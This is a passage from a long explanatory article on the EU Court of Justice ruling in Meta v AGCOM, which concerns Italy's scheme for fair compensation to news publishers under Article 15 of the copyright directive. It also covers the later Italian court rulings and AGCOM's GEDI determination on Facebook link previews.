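# Meta v AGCOM: the EU court ruling on payment to news publishers

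## The dispute between Meta and Italy, and the law behind it

*Meta Platforms Ireland v AGCOM* (Case C-797/23) is a European Union copyright case about how far a country may go in helping news publishers collect payment from online platforms. On 12 May 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, ruled that Italy may have a regulator oversee those payments under certain conditions. Italian law gives publishers a claim to "fair compensation" (*equo compenso*) in return for letting platforms use their articles. Platforms must negotiate and disclose data, and AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, can determine the amount if talks fail. Meta, which owns Facebook, had asked an Italian court to annul AGCOM's rules. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), such a system is compatible with EU law provided that the compensation is payment for the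 publisher's permission, that the publisher can refuse permission or give it for free, and that platforms owe nothing for articles they do not use.

Publishers cared about the case largely because platforms hold the revenue figures, so a newspaper cannot easily tell what Facebook earns from its articles or whether an offer is a good one. The chairman of a publishers' lobby group, quoted in the European Publishers Council's *EPC welcomes landmark CJEU ruling protecting publishers' rights against tech giants*, said that publishers cannot bargain on equal terms without access to that data. Meta worries about facing different duties in different countries. When an adviser to the Court sided with Italy in 2025, a Meta spokesperson complained that "fragmentation stifles innovation and creates uncertainty", as Foo and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters in *EU's top court adviser sides with Italy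 in Meta Platforms dispute*. Meta also objects to paying for links and snippets at all, and it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay, according to The Next Web's *Meta loses Italian publisher pay case at EU's top court*.

### The press publishers' right

The EU law at issue is Article 15 of Directive 2019/790, on copyright in the digital single market. It gives publishers the "press publishers' right", an exclusive right to decide beforehand whether an online service may copy their publications or make them available to the public online.

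The holders are publishers of newspapers, magazines and news websites, and news agencies when they publish. They must be based in the EU. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), this means having a registered office, central administration or principal place of business there. The material must be mainly journalistic writing that a publisher issues under its own editorial control, as part of a regularly updated title, to inform the general public. The definition excludes scientific journals, as well as blogs that no news publisher or similar service provider controls.

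Publishers can enforce the right only against online service providers (which the directive calls "information society service providers"), such as search engines, news aggregators and social networks. According to IPPT's *Article 15*, protection lasts two years from 1 January of the year after publication, so an article from March 2024 is protected until the end of 2026. Article 15 does not protect anything first published before 6 June 2019.

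Several uses need no permission under it:

- private or non-commercial use by individual users;
- hyperlinking;
- the use of individual words or "very short extracts".

The recitals add that the right does not cover the bare facts in a news report and that the usual copyright exceptions, such as quotation for criticism or review, still apply.

Much of the later argument is about how far these exclusions reach. The directive sets no word limit for a very short extract. The recitals say only that the exclusion must not be read so widely that the right stops being effective. The right does not cover a bare link, but Facebook usually turns a shared link into a preview with a headline, an image and a description, which may be more than a link. The exemption for individuals covers a reader who shares an article with friends, but it does not settle whether the platform that displays the post is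 itself using the article.

Journalists keep their own copyright alongside the publishers' rights. A publisher cannot invoke Article 15 against the journalists who wrote its articles, and EU countries must ensure that those journalists receive an appropriate share of what platforms pay.

The European Union explained in the recitals why it created a new right when copyright already protected the articles. Reusing news had become an important source of revenue for aggregators and media monitoring services, while publishers struggled to license that reuse and recoup the cost of producing the news. Publishers often depended on rights that their authors had transferred to them. Because publishers had no right of their own, licensing and enforcement were "often complex and inefficient". The new right was meant to give them something they could license directly.

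But a publisher that refuses to let a platform use its articles may hurt itself more than the platform, because many readers reach a newspaper only through a platform. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the case (an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges), made roughly this point. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), he concluded that the right was meant to set the conditions on which platforms actually use publications and to get publishers a fair share of the resulting revenue, as well as to let publishers block unpaid uses. If he is right, a country that only copied Article 15 into its national law might leave publishers with a right they could not use without harming themselves. Italy's law makes most sense as a response to that problem.

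### What Italy added

An EU directive sets a result, and each country must write its own law to achieve it, a step known as transposition. The deadline for transposing this directive was 7 June 2021. Italy transposed it with a 2021 legislative decree that added Article 43-bis to its 1941 copyright law.

Article 43-bis contains the publishers' right and adds much that Article 15 does not mention. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) lists the main duties. A platform that uses or intends to use press publications must negotiate with their publisher. It must not limit the visibility of the publisher's content in search results during the talks. If the publisher or AGCOM requests the data needed to calculate the compensation, the platform must provide it within 30 days or risk a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. Publishers must keep any commercial information they receive this way confidential.

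If the two sides do not agree on a sum within 30 days of the request to open talks, either may turn to AGCOM. AGCOM then has 60 days to indicate which offer meets its criteria. If it finds that none does, it names a sum itself. Both sides can still go to the ordinary courts, as AGCOM (2023) stressed when it announced the rules.

In Article 43-bis, Parliament and government left AGCOM to write the criteria. AGCOM did so in its *Delibera n. 3/23/CONS* (2023), a resolution of 19 January 2023 that took effect on 24 February. This is the 2023 regulation that Meta challenged. It sets out a method of calculation, under which a publisher can receive up to 70% of the advertising revenue that a platform earns from the publisher's articles, after a deduction for what the publisher earns from the visits the platform sends. It also sets out a procedure for bringing a dispute to AGCOM, including the application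 form. In its impact analysis, AGCOM had considered the looser option of listing criteria without any revenue base or percentage.

AGCOM said it aimed to encourage private deals and narrow the "value gap", the uneven split of online revenue between the platforms and the companies that produce the news. Its figure does not bind the parties. In *Meta v. AGCOM* (2026), Francesco Di Giorgi, an AGCOM official, describes it as a technical benchmark for the negotiations. He has some interest in making the regulator's role sound modest, but AGCOM took the same position in court in 2024, when it argued that the regulation created no duty to negotiate or to take part in the procedure. That claim is narrower than it sounds, because the duty to negotiate comes from Article 43-bis, not the regulation.

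### Meta's challenge

Meta sued in the Lazio court, the regional administrative court in Rome. It asked the judges to annul the 2023 regulation and, for that purpose, to set aside Article 43-bis as well. The Consiglio di Stato's *Ordinanza* (2024), an order from a later stage of the case, lists three grounds:

1. The Italian rules went beyond Article 15 and infringed Meta's freedom to conduct a business and to choose its contracts. Meta also relied on an Italian ban on "gold-plating", which means adding burdens that a directive does not require.
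2. The rules breached the country-of-origin principle, under which an online company answers mainly to the law of the EU country where it is based. For Meta that is Ireland.
3. Italy had failed to notify the rules to the European Commission.

The case reached the EU court in Luxembourg on the first ground. Meta argued that Article 15 gives publishers a right to permit or forbid the use of their work, and that Italy had turned it into a right to be paid. *Should Facebook pay newspapers?*, from the law firm Canella Camaiora, paraphrases Meta as calling this "a kind of news tax". Meta also told the court that publishers voluntarily post the vast majority of the news on Facebook, because the posts bring readers to their sites.

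The case then took more than three years:

- **By May 2023:** Meta's challenge is before the Lazio court.
- **12 December 2023:** The Lazio court rejects the second and third grounds, refers three questions on the first to the Court of Justice, and suspends the regulation in the meantime.
- **March 2024:** The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, reverses the suspension.
- **10 July 2025:** Advocate General Szpunar delivers his Opinion, which largely favours Italy.
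- **12 May 2026:** The Court of Justice gives judgment.
- **9 October 2026:** Italian media report that the Lazio court has rejected Meta's challenge.

Much of the press simplified the case in May 2026. heise online's *ECJ ruling on ancillary copyright* included "Meta must pay for press content in Italy" in its headline, although the article correctly described a suit over criteria. L'Indipendente's *La Corte di giustizia dà ragione all'Italia* (2026) went further, tracing the whole case to AGCOM's July 2025 decision on what Facebook should pay GEDI, the publisher of the newspaper *La Repubblica*.

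Meta was challenging a regulation that sets criteria and a procedure for everyone, not the amount due to any particular publisher. Its challenge had already been in court for months when AGCOM opened the GEDI procedure on 11 September 2023, a date recorded in AGCOM's *Delibera 180/25/CONS* (2025). AGCOM issued its determination almost nineteen months after the Lazio court had sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice. The two proceedings are easy to confuse because GEDI intervened in Meta's case, as the title page of Szpunar's *Conclusioni dell'avvocato generale* (2025) shows, and AGCOM's determination carries the same date as that Opinion.

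The Lazio court had given only a brief reason for the suspension, referring to the immediate enforceability of the rules. AGCOM appealed, backed by the Italian newspaper publishers' federation, FIEG. *Fieg with Agcom at the Council of State*, in L'Unione Sarda, reported FIEG's statement that the suspension in effect freed the platforms from their duties under the statute. This was an overstatement, because the parties agreed at the hearing that the court had suspended AGCOM's acts but not Article 43-bis. Publishers kept their right and could still sue on it, but for about three months they lost AGCOM's criteria and the procedure for obtaining a figure from it. The loss had a practical effect because publishers had already filed eight applications, half against media monitoring and press review firms and half against online service providers.

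The Consiglio di Stato found that Meta had shown no urgent harm. The fines Meta feared were a future risk, and any loss would be financial and therefore recoverable. The loss would also come from a later AGCOM decision, which Meta could challenge at the time, and not from the regulation itself. The judges expressly left aside whether Article 43-bis properly transposed Article 15. Their order meant that the regulation was in force for the rest of the Luxembourg proceedings, so AGCOM could decide the GEDI dispute ten months before the Court of Justice ruled.

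### What a preliminary ruling decides

The May 2026 judgment is a preliminary ruling. When a national court has to apply EU law and is unsure what it means, it can pause the case and put questions to the Court of Justice. The Court interprets the EU rule, and the national court then decides the dispute in line with that interpretation. The Court does not annul or approve the national law. Other EU courts that face a similar issue must also follow the interpretation, so the judgment affects cases outside Italy. An Advocate General's Opinion, by contrast, is not binding.

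The ruling is worded indirectly because the Court was answering questions from the Lazio court, not deciding the case itself. In the operative part, reproduced in *CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment* (2026) from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the Court held that Article 15 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights must be interpreted as "not precluding" certain national legislation, "provided that" it meets certain conditions. The Lazio court had to check whether the Italian legislation met them. The Court also considered only Article 15 and the Charter. Meta had tried to raise its country-of-origin and notification arguments in Luxembourg too, but the Lazio court had already rejected those and had not asked about them.

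The ruling of 12 May did not add to what Meta owed any publisher. The same day, the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati warned in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* (Rosati, 2026) that early summaries of the ruling as a win for the media over Big Tech might be "both inappropriate and incorrect", and that Italy could not yet consider its approach safe.

Five months later, a Lazio court ruling removed most of the legal risk to Italy's rules. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria* and il Giornale's *Fieg* (2026) both reported on 9 October that the court had rejected Meta's challenge and found the rules consistent with EU law and the Italian constitution. Both reports rely on a statement from FIEG, an ally of the winning side. Appeals from the Lazio court go to the Council of State.

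## What the Court of Justice decided, and whether the Italian rules pass its test

The Court of Justice left it to the Lazio court to decide whether Italy's rules were lawful, but it set out what that court had to check. The operative part of the judgment, the short passage at the end that contains the binding answer, begins with a description of a scheme much like Italy's, in which publishers receive fair remuneration in return for permission and a regulator has the same powers as AGCOM. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni* (2026), the Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges for the more important cases, held that EU law allows such a scheme on three conditions:

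1. Publishers can still refuse permission, or give it for free.
2. Platforms do not have to make any payment unrelated to their use of press publications.
3. The obligations and penalties that platforms face are proportionate.

Any EU country that wants a similar scheme has to meet these conditions, which rule out some schemes that would be simpler to run. If a country let social networks use any news article as long as they paid publishers a fixed tariff, the scheme would fail because publishers could no longer refuse consent. A levy on every large platform, whether or not it carries news, would fail because the payment would not depend on use.

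A law that forced every publisher to charge would fail too, even if the platforms were willing to pay. Some publishers, such as local papers, may well prefer to let platforms like Facebook show their articles for free. Szpunar (2025), in *Conclusioni dell’avvocato generale Maciej Szpunar*, noted that large titles suffer most when people read the news on a platform without visiting the newspaper's site, while small and local publishers tend to gain from readers they could not otherwise reach.

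### A disagreement about Italian law

Much of the argument before the Court of Justice was about the meaning of Italian law, which the Court has no power to interpret. Under paragraph 8 of Article 43-bis, platforms owe publishers fair compensation for the online use of their publications. Meta read this as a new right to payment that Italy had added to the exclusive right. The Lazio court seemed to agree. When it referred the case (in non-final judgment No. 18790/2023, according to Canella Camaiora), it asked about payment obligations "in addition to" the exclusive rights in Article 15.

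The Italian government replied that fair compensation is simply the price negotiated for permission. Szpunar reported that the publishers' organisations took the same view, and so did AGCOM, according to the European Commission. Szpunar called the disagreement profound and said that only the Italian courts could resolve it.

The outcome depended on whether the government or Meta had read Article 43-bis correctly, because EU law permits the government's version and forbids Meta's. In paragraph 42 of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union merged the Lazio court's three questions into one and reworded them. The new question concerned remuneration "in return for the authorisation" to use publications, which was Italy's account of its own law, rather than payment in addition to the exclusive right. If the Lazio court had later decided that Meta's reading was correct, the ruling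 would not have helped Italy.

### What a country may add to Article 15

According to Rosati, the Court held that Article 15 fully harmonises the publishers' right, so a country cannot define the right in its own way or make it wider or narrower. But Article 15 contains no detailed rules on how to put the right into practice. Countries can write those themselves, as long as they respect the general aim of the directive and the particular aim of Article 15, which includes making it easier for publishers to license their work.

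The rights in Article 15 come from an older copyright directive, 2001/29, under which holders of related rights decide whether to license their material and freely agree the terms with whoever wants it. Meta argued that press publishers had received exactly the same kind of right, and that public authorities had no right to take part in the negotiations.

Szpunar disagreed. He reasoned that if the EU legislature had wanted only that, it could have added press publishers to the lists of rightholders in the older directive. Instead it created a much narrower right, which lasts only two years, while related rights normally last fifty. He concluded that the legislature had designed the new right for a particular purpose, and that countries needed wide discretion to make it work.

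A recital in the directive supports Meta by stating that the publishers' rights should have the same scope as those in the older directive. Szpunar could answer only that the wording of Article 15 contradicts the recital. He also argued, more convincingly, that a directive fixes a result and leaves the means to each country, and that a rule about how two companies negotiate a licence is a means. If a country made streaming services disclose their revenue before negotiating with record companies, the record companies would still hold the same right.

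Meta also warned that different national rules would fragment the EU's internal market. Szpunar accepted that there would be some fragmentation, but thought this was normal in copyright, where companies usually obtain licences country by country and collective rights management bodies operate nationally. He added that Belgium, France and Spain had also gone beyond granting publishers only an exclusive right. He answered Meta's legal objection better than its practical one, since a company that runs the same service across the EU may still have to follow several different procedures.

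### Why publishers must be able to say no

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, which Rosati quotes, the Court set the main limit on national discretion. A country may not replace the exclusive right with "a mere right to compensation", under which publishers could collect money for online uses but not prohibit them. The Court calls the exclusive right "preventive", meaning that a platform needs permission before it uses an article, and paying later does not make up for failing to ask.

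The power to refuse matters even though most publishers want the money and few want to disappear from Facebook. A newspaper that lives on subscriptions may prefer to keep its articles off a platform. The power to refuse also helps publishers bargain, because a publisher that could only claim a tariff would have no way to hold out for more.

As Szpunar explained, settled case law already prevents a country from taking this choice away from the holders of an exclusive right, even if it pays them for the loss, unless EU law provides an exception. A country can, however, change how holders give permission, for example by having an organisation manage the rights of many holders together or by presuming that they consent unless they object.

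Publishers' freedom to license their work for free follows from the same idea. An exclusive right does not include a right to payment that its holder cannot give up, and a recital in the directive confirms that rightholders may allow free use of their work.

A regulator's figure therefore cannot bind the publisher. If AGCOM valued a newspaper's articles at €1 million a year and the newspaper wanted €2 million, the newspaper would have to remain free to refuse and withhold its articles.

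### No duties without use

Article 15 concerns platforms that themselves use press publications. If a platform neither uses publishers' work nor intends to, the article "in no way guarantees [publishers] remuneration", according to the judgment as quoted by Rosati. The Court applied the same limit to the duties to disclose data and not to reduce the visibility of publishers' content during talks, so a country cannot impose those duties on such a platform.

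The reference to intended use makes sense because platforms need permission before they use content. If the duties began only with actual use, they would apply to a platform that used content without asking but not to one that asked first. Szpunar added that a country could not make platforms negotiate over uses they do not plan, or make them carry news against their will.

Szpunar thought that the ban on reducing visibility was not an indirect duty to carry news, because articles that appear in search results are presumably already in use and the ban begins only once talks have started. The Court of Justice of the European Union similarly explained in its press release, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications to be* (2026), that without the ban a platform could put pressure on a publisher by cutting its visibility during the talks, or conceal how much its articles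 are worth.

The Court did not decide whether Facebook itself uses the articles that people post on it. Rosati expects litigation in several countries over whether such platforms do. The answer affects access to data as well as payment, because a platform that denies using a publisher's articles can also deny that it owes the publisher any data, including data that might prove the use.

### The freedom to conduct a business

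A national rule that complies with Article 15 can still breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Meta relied on Article 16 of the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. Meta argued that the Italian rules were disproportionate and made offering services in Italy less attractive to companies based in other EU countries.

Belgium and Denmark questioned whether the Court of Justice should consider the Charter at all. Belgium doubted that the Charter applied, because it binds countries only when they implement EU law and some of the Italian measures went beyond the directive. Denmark complained that the Lazio court had not properly explained why the rules might interfere too much with business freedom. The Court rejected both objections in paragraphs 39 to 41. Italy had adopted Article 43-bis expressly to transpose the directive, and transposition always counts as implementing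 EU law. The Charter therefore also applies to measures that a country adds when transposing a directive, even if the directive did not require them.

The Lazio court had also asked about a principle of free competition, which it attributed to Article 109 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court admitted the question only as far as it concerned the Charter. Szpunar had pointed out that Article 109 is about state aid and contains no such principle.

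The Court then considered the Charter in paragraphs 84 to 97. Article 16 covers the freedom to carry on a business, freedom of contract and free competition. Freedom of contract includes the choice of whom to do business with and what price to charge. The Court noted in paragraph 86 that an obligation to enter into a contract is a "substantial limitation" of that freedom.

In paragraph 90 the judges identified the Italian measures that limit Meta's freedom: the duty to supply data or face a fine, the duty not to reduce visibility during talks, and AGCOM's powers relating to both. They did not list the duty to negotiate. The press release does, but it does not bind the Court, so paragraph 90 is the better guide. One likely explanation is that a platform needs permission to use protected articles anyway, so a duty to discuss the terms limits its freedom only a little, whereas a duty to sign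 a contract would limit it more.

Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limitation on a freedom only if it has a basis in law, respects the essence of the freedom, is proportionate, and serves either a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of other people.

Nobody disputed that the duties have a basis in law, since they appear in Italy's copyright statute (paragraph 91). Szpunar saw no threat to the essence of the freedom, because the Italian rules do not force anyone to do business on binding terms. On the purpose of the rules, the Court of Justice pointed to two aims of EU law: a fair and well-functioning copyright market, and the chance for publishers to recover what they invest in producing news.

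To be proportionate, the measures must be suitable for their purpose and necessary to achieve it, and their burden must not be excessive compared with the aim. The Court found in paragraph 94 that legislation like Italy's is suitable.

The main argument for necessity is that only platforms have the information needed to value the articles, such as the revenue they earn or expect from them. Szpunar called access to this information indispensable for fair negotiations in a market where publishers depend on a few near-monopolies. It is hard to think of a milder measure that would work. Voluntary disclosure would leave the decision to the platforms, which benefit from keeping the figures secret.

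This argument supports the duty to disclose data better than it supports AGCOM's power to name a sum. A publisher with the figures could, in principle, negotiate without a regulator. Szpunar justified the power partly by the imbalance between the parties and partly by the right being too new to have a well-defined market value. The second reason will weaken as publishers and platforms sign more deals.

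In paragraphs 96 and 97, the Court of Justice of the European Union weighed the platforms' freedom to conduct a business against the publishers' rights to intellectual property, under Article 17(2) of the Charter, and to the freedom and pluralism of the media, under Article 11(2). The publishers had an advantage from the start because the Charter recognises business freedom only "in accordance with EU law and national laws and practices", which the Court has long taken to allow a broad range of public intervention (paragraph 87). The Court describes the article protecting media freedom, however, as one of the essential foundations of a pluralist, democratic society. It concluded that the Italian limits on business freedom appeared justified and proportionate, but left the Lazio court to verify this.

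Payment is less closely tied to pluralism than this language suggests. Article 43-bis requires AGCOM to consider, among other things, a publisher's importance in the market and the number of journalists it employs. Large groups may therefore collect much more than small titles, although a plural press needs both.

Szpunar had proposed a more lenient standard, under which limits on business freedom breach the Charter only in exceptional cases, when they are manifestly disproportionate or empty the freedom of its substance. He also answered Meta's point about free competition by arguing that measures that strengthen publishers' bargaining power help competition. Platforms distribute publishers' work and also compete with them for readers and advertising, which gives a dominant platform unusual opportunities to abuse its position.

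### The arguments that the Court left aside

Meta also argued that the Italian rules were "technical regulations", which Italy should have notified to the European Commission under Directive 2015/1535, and that they breached the country-of-origin principle in Article 3 of the Directive on electronic commerce. The Court of Justice recorded both arguments in paragraph 43, but in paragraph 47 it confined its analysis to Article 15 and the Charter.

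The Court has therefore neither accepted nor rejected these two arguments. They also matter in practice. Germany had its own law for press publishers before the EU did, and as Szpunar mentions in a footnote, that law came before the Court of Justice in 2019 because Germany had not notified it. A platform could still raise both arguments against a similar scheme in another country and ask the national court to refer them to the Court of Justice.

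### Whether a regulator's price can bind a platform

The judgment closely follows Advocate General Szpunar's Opinion, with one difference that could matter for other countries. Szpunar proposed the same conditions on consent and use, but his remaining condition was that national rules must not restrict the parties' freedom of contract in a binding way. The title of the press release on his Opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar* (2025), highlights this condition: countries may support publishers "provided that such measures do not undermine freedom of contract".

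He saw AGCOM's role as fairly modest. It could help the parties and check that they met their obligations, but it could not force them to sign a contract or dictate its terms. He read both AGCOM's criteria and the sum it names as non-binding, so the parties could sign on the basis of that sum, agree on another or walk away. AGCOM could still fine a platform for withholding data, as long as the fine was proportionate.

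The Court did not put this condition in the operative part. It required proportionality instead, and it described an authority with the power "to determine the amount" of the remuneration, whereas Szpunar had written of an authority proposing an amount. The change may mean very little. Italy maintained that AGCOM's figure was not binding, so the judges may have seen no need to make that a condition.

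But the wording also allows a country to argue that it may impose a binding price on a platform that chooses to use news. Such a law could satisfy the condition on consent, because the publisher could still refuse, and the condition on use, because the platform could avoid paying by not using the articles. The country would then have to show that a binding price was proportionate, which would be difficult given what the Court wrote in paragraph 86 about the freedom to set prices and the seriousness of an obligation to contract. Italy does not need to win this argument as long as AGCOM's figure remains a benchmark.

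### Applying the test to Article 43-bis

Most of the Italian text supports the government's position on consent. Paragraph 1 of Article 43-bis, which Szpunar reproduces in his Opinion, gives publishers exclusive rights. Paragraph 9 covers negotiations for a contract to use those rights, which would make little sense if platforms could use publishers' articles without a contract. Szpunar found nothing in Article 43-bis that stops a publisher from refusing permission or granting it for free.

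The difficulty is the term "fair compensation" in paragraph 8, which Szpunar considered a poor choice because in copyright law it suggests payment for a use that the rightholder cannot prevent. He mentioned one scholarly explanation, that the Italian legislature borrowed the term from the rules on private copying, under which people may make certain copies without permission and rightholders receive compensation.

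National courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can, a principle that Rosati calls *Marleasing*, after the case. A court can therefore read the awkward phrase "fair compensation" as payment for permission, and the rest of Article 43-bis makes that a natural reading.

Paragraph 11 raises a harder problem because it might let a platform obtain a court order forcing a publisher to license its articles, which Szpunar thought would be incompatible with Article 15. If the parties do not sign a contract after AGCOM has named a sum, either can go to the ordinary courts. The provision mentions an action for abuse of economic dependence, which Italian law gives to businesses that rely heavily on a stronger partner. According to the Italian government, a court hearing that action can only find that one party has abused the other's dependence. But the provision allows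 the parties to sue "also" (*anche*) for that purpose, and Szpunar observed that the word could suggest other kinds of claim. The operative part of the judgment does not deal with this possibility, so an Italian court would have to rule out such orders when it interprets the provision.

The condition on use is easier for the payment rules to meet. Fair compensation is due "for the online use" of publications, and paragraph 6 of Article 43-bis repeats the exclusions in Article 15. The formula in the 2023 regulation also links payment to use, because a platform that uses none of a publisher's articles earns no advertising revenue from them and so owes nothing.

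The Italian wording is less clear about the other duties. Paragraph 12 requires platforms to supply the data needed to calculate the compensation, but it does not expressly limit this duty to platforms that use or intend to use the articles. One can argue that no data is needed where no compensation is due, but an Italian court still has to adopt that reading for the data duty to comply with the ruling.

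Several features of the scheme help Italy on proportionality. The fine applies to platforms that fail to provide data, not to those that merely reject AGCOM's figure or cut a publisher's visibility without justification during the talks. A court can, however, consider such a cut when deciding whether the platform negotiated in good faith. The statute caps the fine at 1% of the platform's turnover in the last financial year, but the 2023 regulation, as Szpunar summarises it, counts only turnover on the national market, which makes the possible fine far smaller for a company of Meta's size.

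AGCOM could still use its powers disproportionately, for example by demanding far more data than it needs or imposing the maximum fine for a short delay. That would be a reason to annul the particular decision, but it would not make the scheme itself unlawful. As written, Article 43-bis can pass the Court's test, although the Italian courts have to interpret some of it carefully.

### How publishers and lawyers read the ruling

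In May, the European Publishers Council welcomed the judgment as a landmark and said, accurately, that it confirmed countries can require fair remuneration when online services use publishers' content. But it also wrongly claimed that the Court had agreed with AGCOM that Meta should compensate publishers for using snippets of their articles. The Court made no finding about what Meta uses or owes, and Article 15 does not protect very short extracts, so some snippets may need no permission.

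Other readers also presented the ruling as an approval of the Italian system. Di Giorgi, who works for the defendant, wrote that the Court "confirms the Italian model" and called the judgment its first interpretation of Article 15. The lawyer Angela Saltarelli (2026), who had no such stake, likewise wrote in *Press publishers’ rights and digital platforms* that the Court had confirmed that the Italian framework was compatible with the directive. Both left out of their titles that compatibility depended on conditions the Lazio court had yet to check. In a more cautious summary, *European Court of Justice*, the University of Padova's Centro Diritti Umani wrote that the Court had clarified the limits within which countries may regulate the remuneration.

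EU countries can add procedures, duties to disclose information and a regulator, but they cannot extend the publishers' rights in Article 15, because the article fully harmonises them. For instance, a country that gave publishers a claim for bare links would enlarge the right, however carefully it designed the procedure. PPC Land's *CJEU backs Italy's publisher pay rules in Meta challenge* (2026) is therefore only partly right that countries can go "substantially further than the baseline rights".

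Rosati argued that it would be reckless to overlook the Court's caveats, because the result depended on whether publishers kept a genuine exclusive right and whether platforms themselves used the articles. She also saw implications for proposals to let AI developers train on protected works without consent in return for payment.

On the law, Rosati's account is closer to the judgment than the publishers'. But the publishers had good reason to be pleased. Meta had argued that Article 15 left no room for a regulator in these negotiations, and if the Court had agreed, AGCOM would have lost its criteria and its power to name a sum. The condition on consent also does publishers very little harm, since it protects their own power to refuse. The condition on use, however, could cost them a lot of money. If courts decide that Facebook does not itself use most of the articles that appear on it, publishers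 will not collect much, even though the legal framework is sound.

### The Lazio court's judgment

The Lazio court rejected Meta's challenge in October 2026. Andrea Riffeser Monti, the president of FIEG, said the judgment confirmed the full legitimacy of AGCOM's regulation, il Giornale reported on 9 October. The same day, AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio said that the court had confirmed AGCOM's position and that journalists' work should be paid for, according to a headline from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Neither statement explains how the judges dealt with consent, use and proportionality.

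Some of this follows from the result. The court had to interpret fair compensation as payment for permission, because paragraph 62 of the Luxembourg judgment rules out a scheme in which publishers can claim money but not refuse permission. This was a change of position if Szpunar was right that the court leaned towards Meta's interpretation when it referred the case. The court also had to accept that the duties are proportionate, at least as general rules, and apply only to platforms that use or intend to use press publications.

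The result does not show that Facebook uses any particular publisher's articles, because the judges were reviewing a set of rules, not a claim for payment. Szpunar had similarly described the case before the Lazio court as an abstract review of legality. Meta can accept that the regulation is valid and still deny that it owes a given publisher anything.

Meta had also relied on fundamental rights in the Italian constitution, over which the Court of Justice has no jurisdiction. According to FIEG, the Lazio court rejected that argument too. In his statement, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor also carried, Riffeser Monti said he hoped that publishers' right to compensation would now take full effect through the application of AGCOM's regulation.

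The reports of 9 October do not mention an appeal by Meta, but they appeared on the day the news broke, so this does not show that Meta has accepted the result. An appeal would go to the Council of State, which could decide for itself whether Article 43-bis meets the conditions. As a court of last instance, it must normally refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice if the answer is unclear and necessary to decide the case. If Italian procedure still allows Meta to rely on its notification and country-of-origin arguments, an appeal could bring them before the Court of Justice after all.

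## Deciding whether a platform uses a press publication

A publisher seeking fair compensation must first establish that its title is a press publication, that the platform displays more than a very short extract of it, and that the platform itself, not just the people who post there, uses the material. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025), the GEDI determination, addresses all three points for one publisher's articles on Facebook in 2022. AGCOM issued it before the Court of Justice gave judgment, so it could not consider the Court's condition on use.

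### Which titles count as press publications

GEDI first asked Meta to negotiate in June 2023 and listed 48 web domains. Meta objected that some were not journalistic, and in August GEDI sent a shorter list of 25. In 2024 it added titles that it had owned during the year in dispute but had sold after the end of 2022, which brought the total to 33.

The two sides disagreed about two parts of the definition in Article 43-bis. The first is that a press publication consists mainly of written work, although it can include photographs and video. The second is that it informs the public about news "or other topics".

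Meta took "other topics" to mean current affairs, which would have excluded many of GEDI's specialist sites, such as Il Gusto (food), Formula Passion (motor racing) and MyMovies (film). AGCOM rejected this reading because both the directive and the Italian statute expressly include special-interest magazines. A popular science magazine like *Le Scienze*, which was also on GEDI's list, can therefore qualify even though an academic journal cannot. AGCOM seems clearly right, since a food magazine would rarely pass a current affairs test.

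The radio stations GEDI owned, Radio Capital, Deejay and m2o, were harder to assess because their websites carry mostly audio and video. Meta wanted to exclude these sites entirely. GEDI replied that podcasts and videos also inform the public, and that the law should not penalise a publisher for using them. AGCOM accepted only the stations' home pages and their "news" or "magazine" sections, where it found articles made up mainly of text with pictures. When it later calculated the sum, it counted the radio titles at one third because about two thirds of their output was purely audio or video.

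Meta also objected to including specialist periodicals such as the geopolitics magazine *Limes*, which sell complete issues to subscribers as PDF files. Facebook users cannot share individual articles from those files, so Meta argued that no online use was possible. AGCOM answered that the periodicals' websites also carry some free articles. That is enough to keep the periodicals in the claim, but it does not show that people shared many of their articles.

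The last site in doubt was GEDI Visual, which publishes multimedia stories and sends readers to GEDI's other sites to view them. AGCOM treated these stories as part of the other titles and did not count them again.

### When an extract is too short to need permission

Paragraph 7 of Article 43-bis defines a very short extract as any portion of a publication that does not remove the need to read the whole article. AGCOM describes this as a test of substitution. If the extract tells readers what they wanted to know, the platform needs permission to show it.

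Italy could have set a maximum number of words instead. A word limit would be far easier to apply, since a platform could cut every extract to the permitted length and know that it owed nothing. But it would ignore how much readers learn from an extract. "The central bank has cut interest rates by half a point" is only eleven words long, but it may be all that most people want from the article, so under the Italian test the platform might need permission to show it. The platform might not need permission to show the first hundred words of a long investigation if they reveal almost nothing.

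This is an odd result for an exemption meant for very short extracts, and it may conflict with the directive. Because Article 15 fully harmonises the publishers' right, its exemptions presumably have to mean the same thing in every EU country. The Italian test may make the right wider than the directive allows if it protects some extracts that are very short by any ordinary standard, or narrower if it exempts some long ones.

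AGCOM relied on the recital under which the exemption must not make the right ineffective. The recital supports looking at what an extract does for the reader, but it could also mean that an extract must be both short and harmless to be exempt. The operative part of the May 2026 judgment, as FRA reproduces it, does not define the term.

### How AGCOM applied the test to link previews

When somebody pastes an article's address into a Facebook post, Facebook's software fetches the page and takes the preview's headline, picture and description from it. Publishers can choose the text and picture by adding tags to the page's code. Meta calls the process rich-rendering.

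Meta accepted that creating a preview can count as reproducing an article or communicating it to the public, which is why its offer to GEDI covered Facebook. But it argued that it owes nothing for most previews because they are very short extracts.

AGCOM disagreed. It found that a preview can work as a summary of the news with all the essentials, and that it even resembles a small article because it shows the newspaper's name, the headline and the main facts. It concluded that the average user who sees a preview may not need to read the full article.

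In support of this, GEDI had pointed out that Meta advises publishers not to lure readers with teasing headlines and to write accurate, informative text in their posts. A publisher that follows this advice reveals more of the story in the preview.

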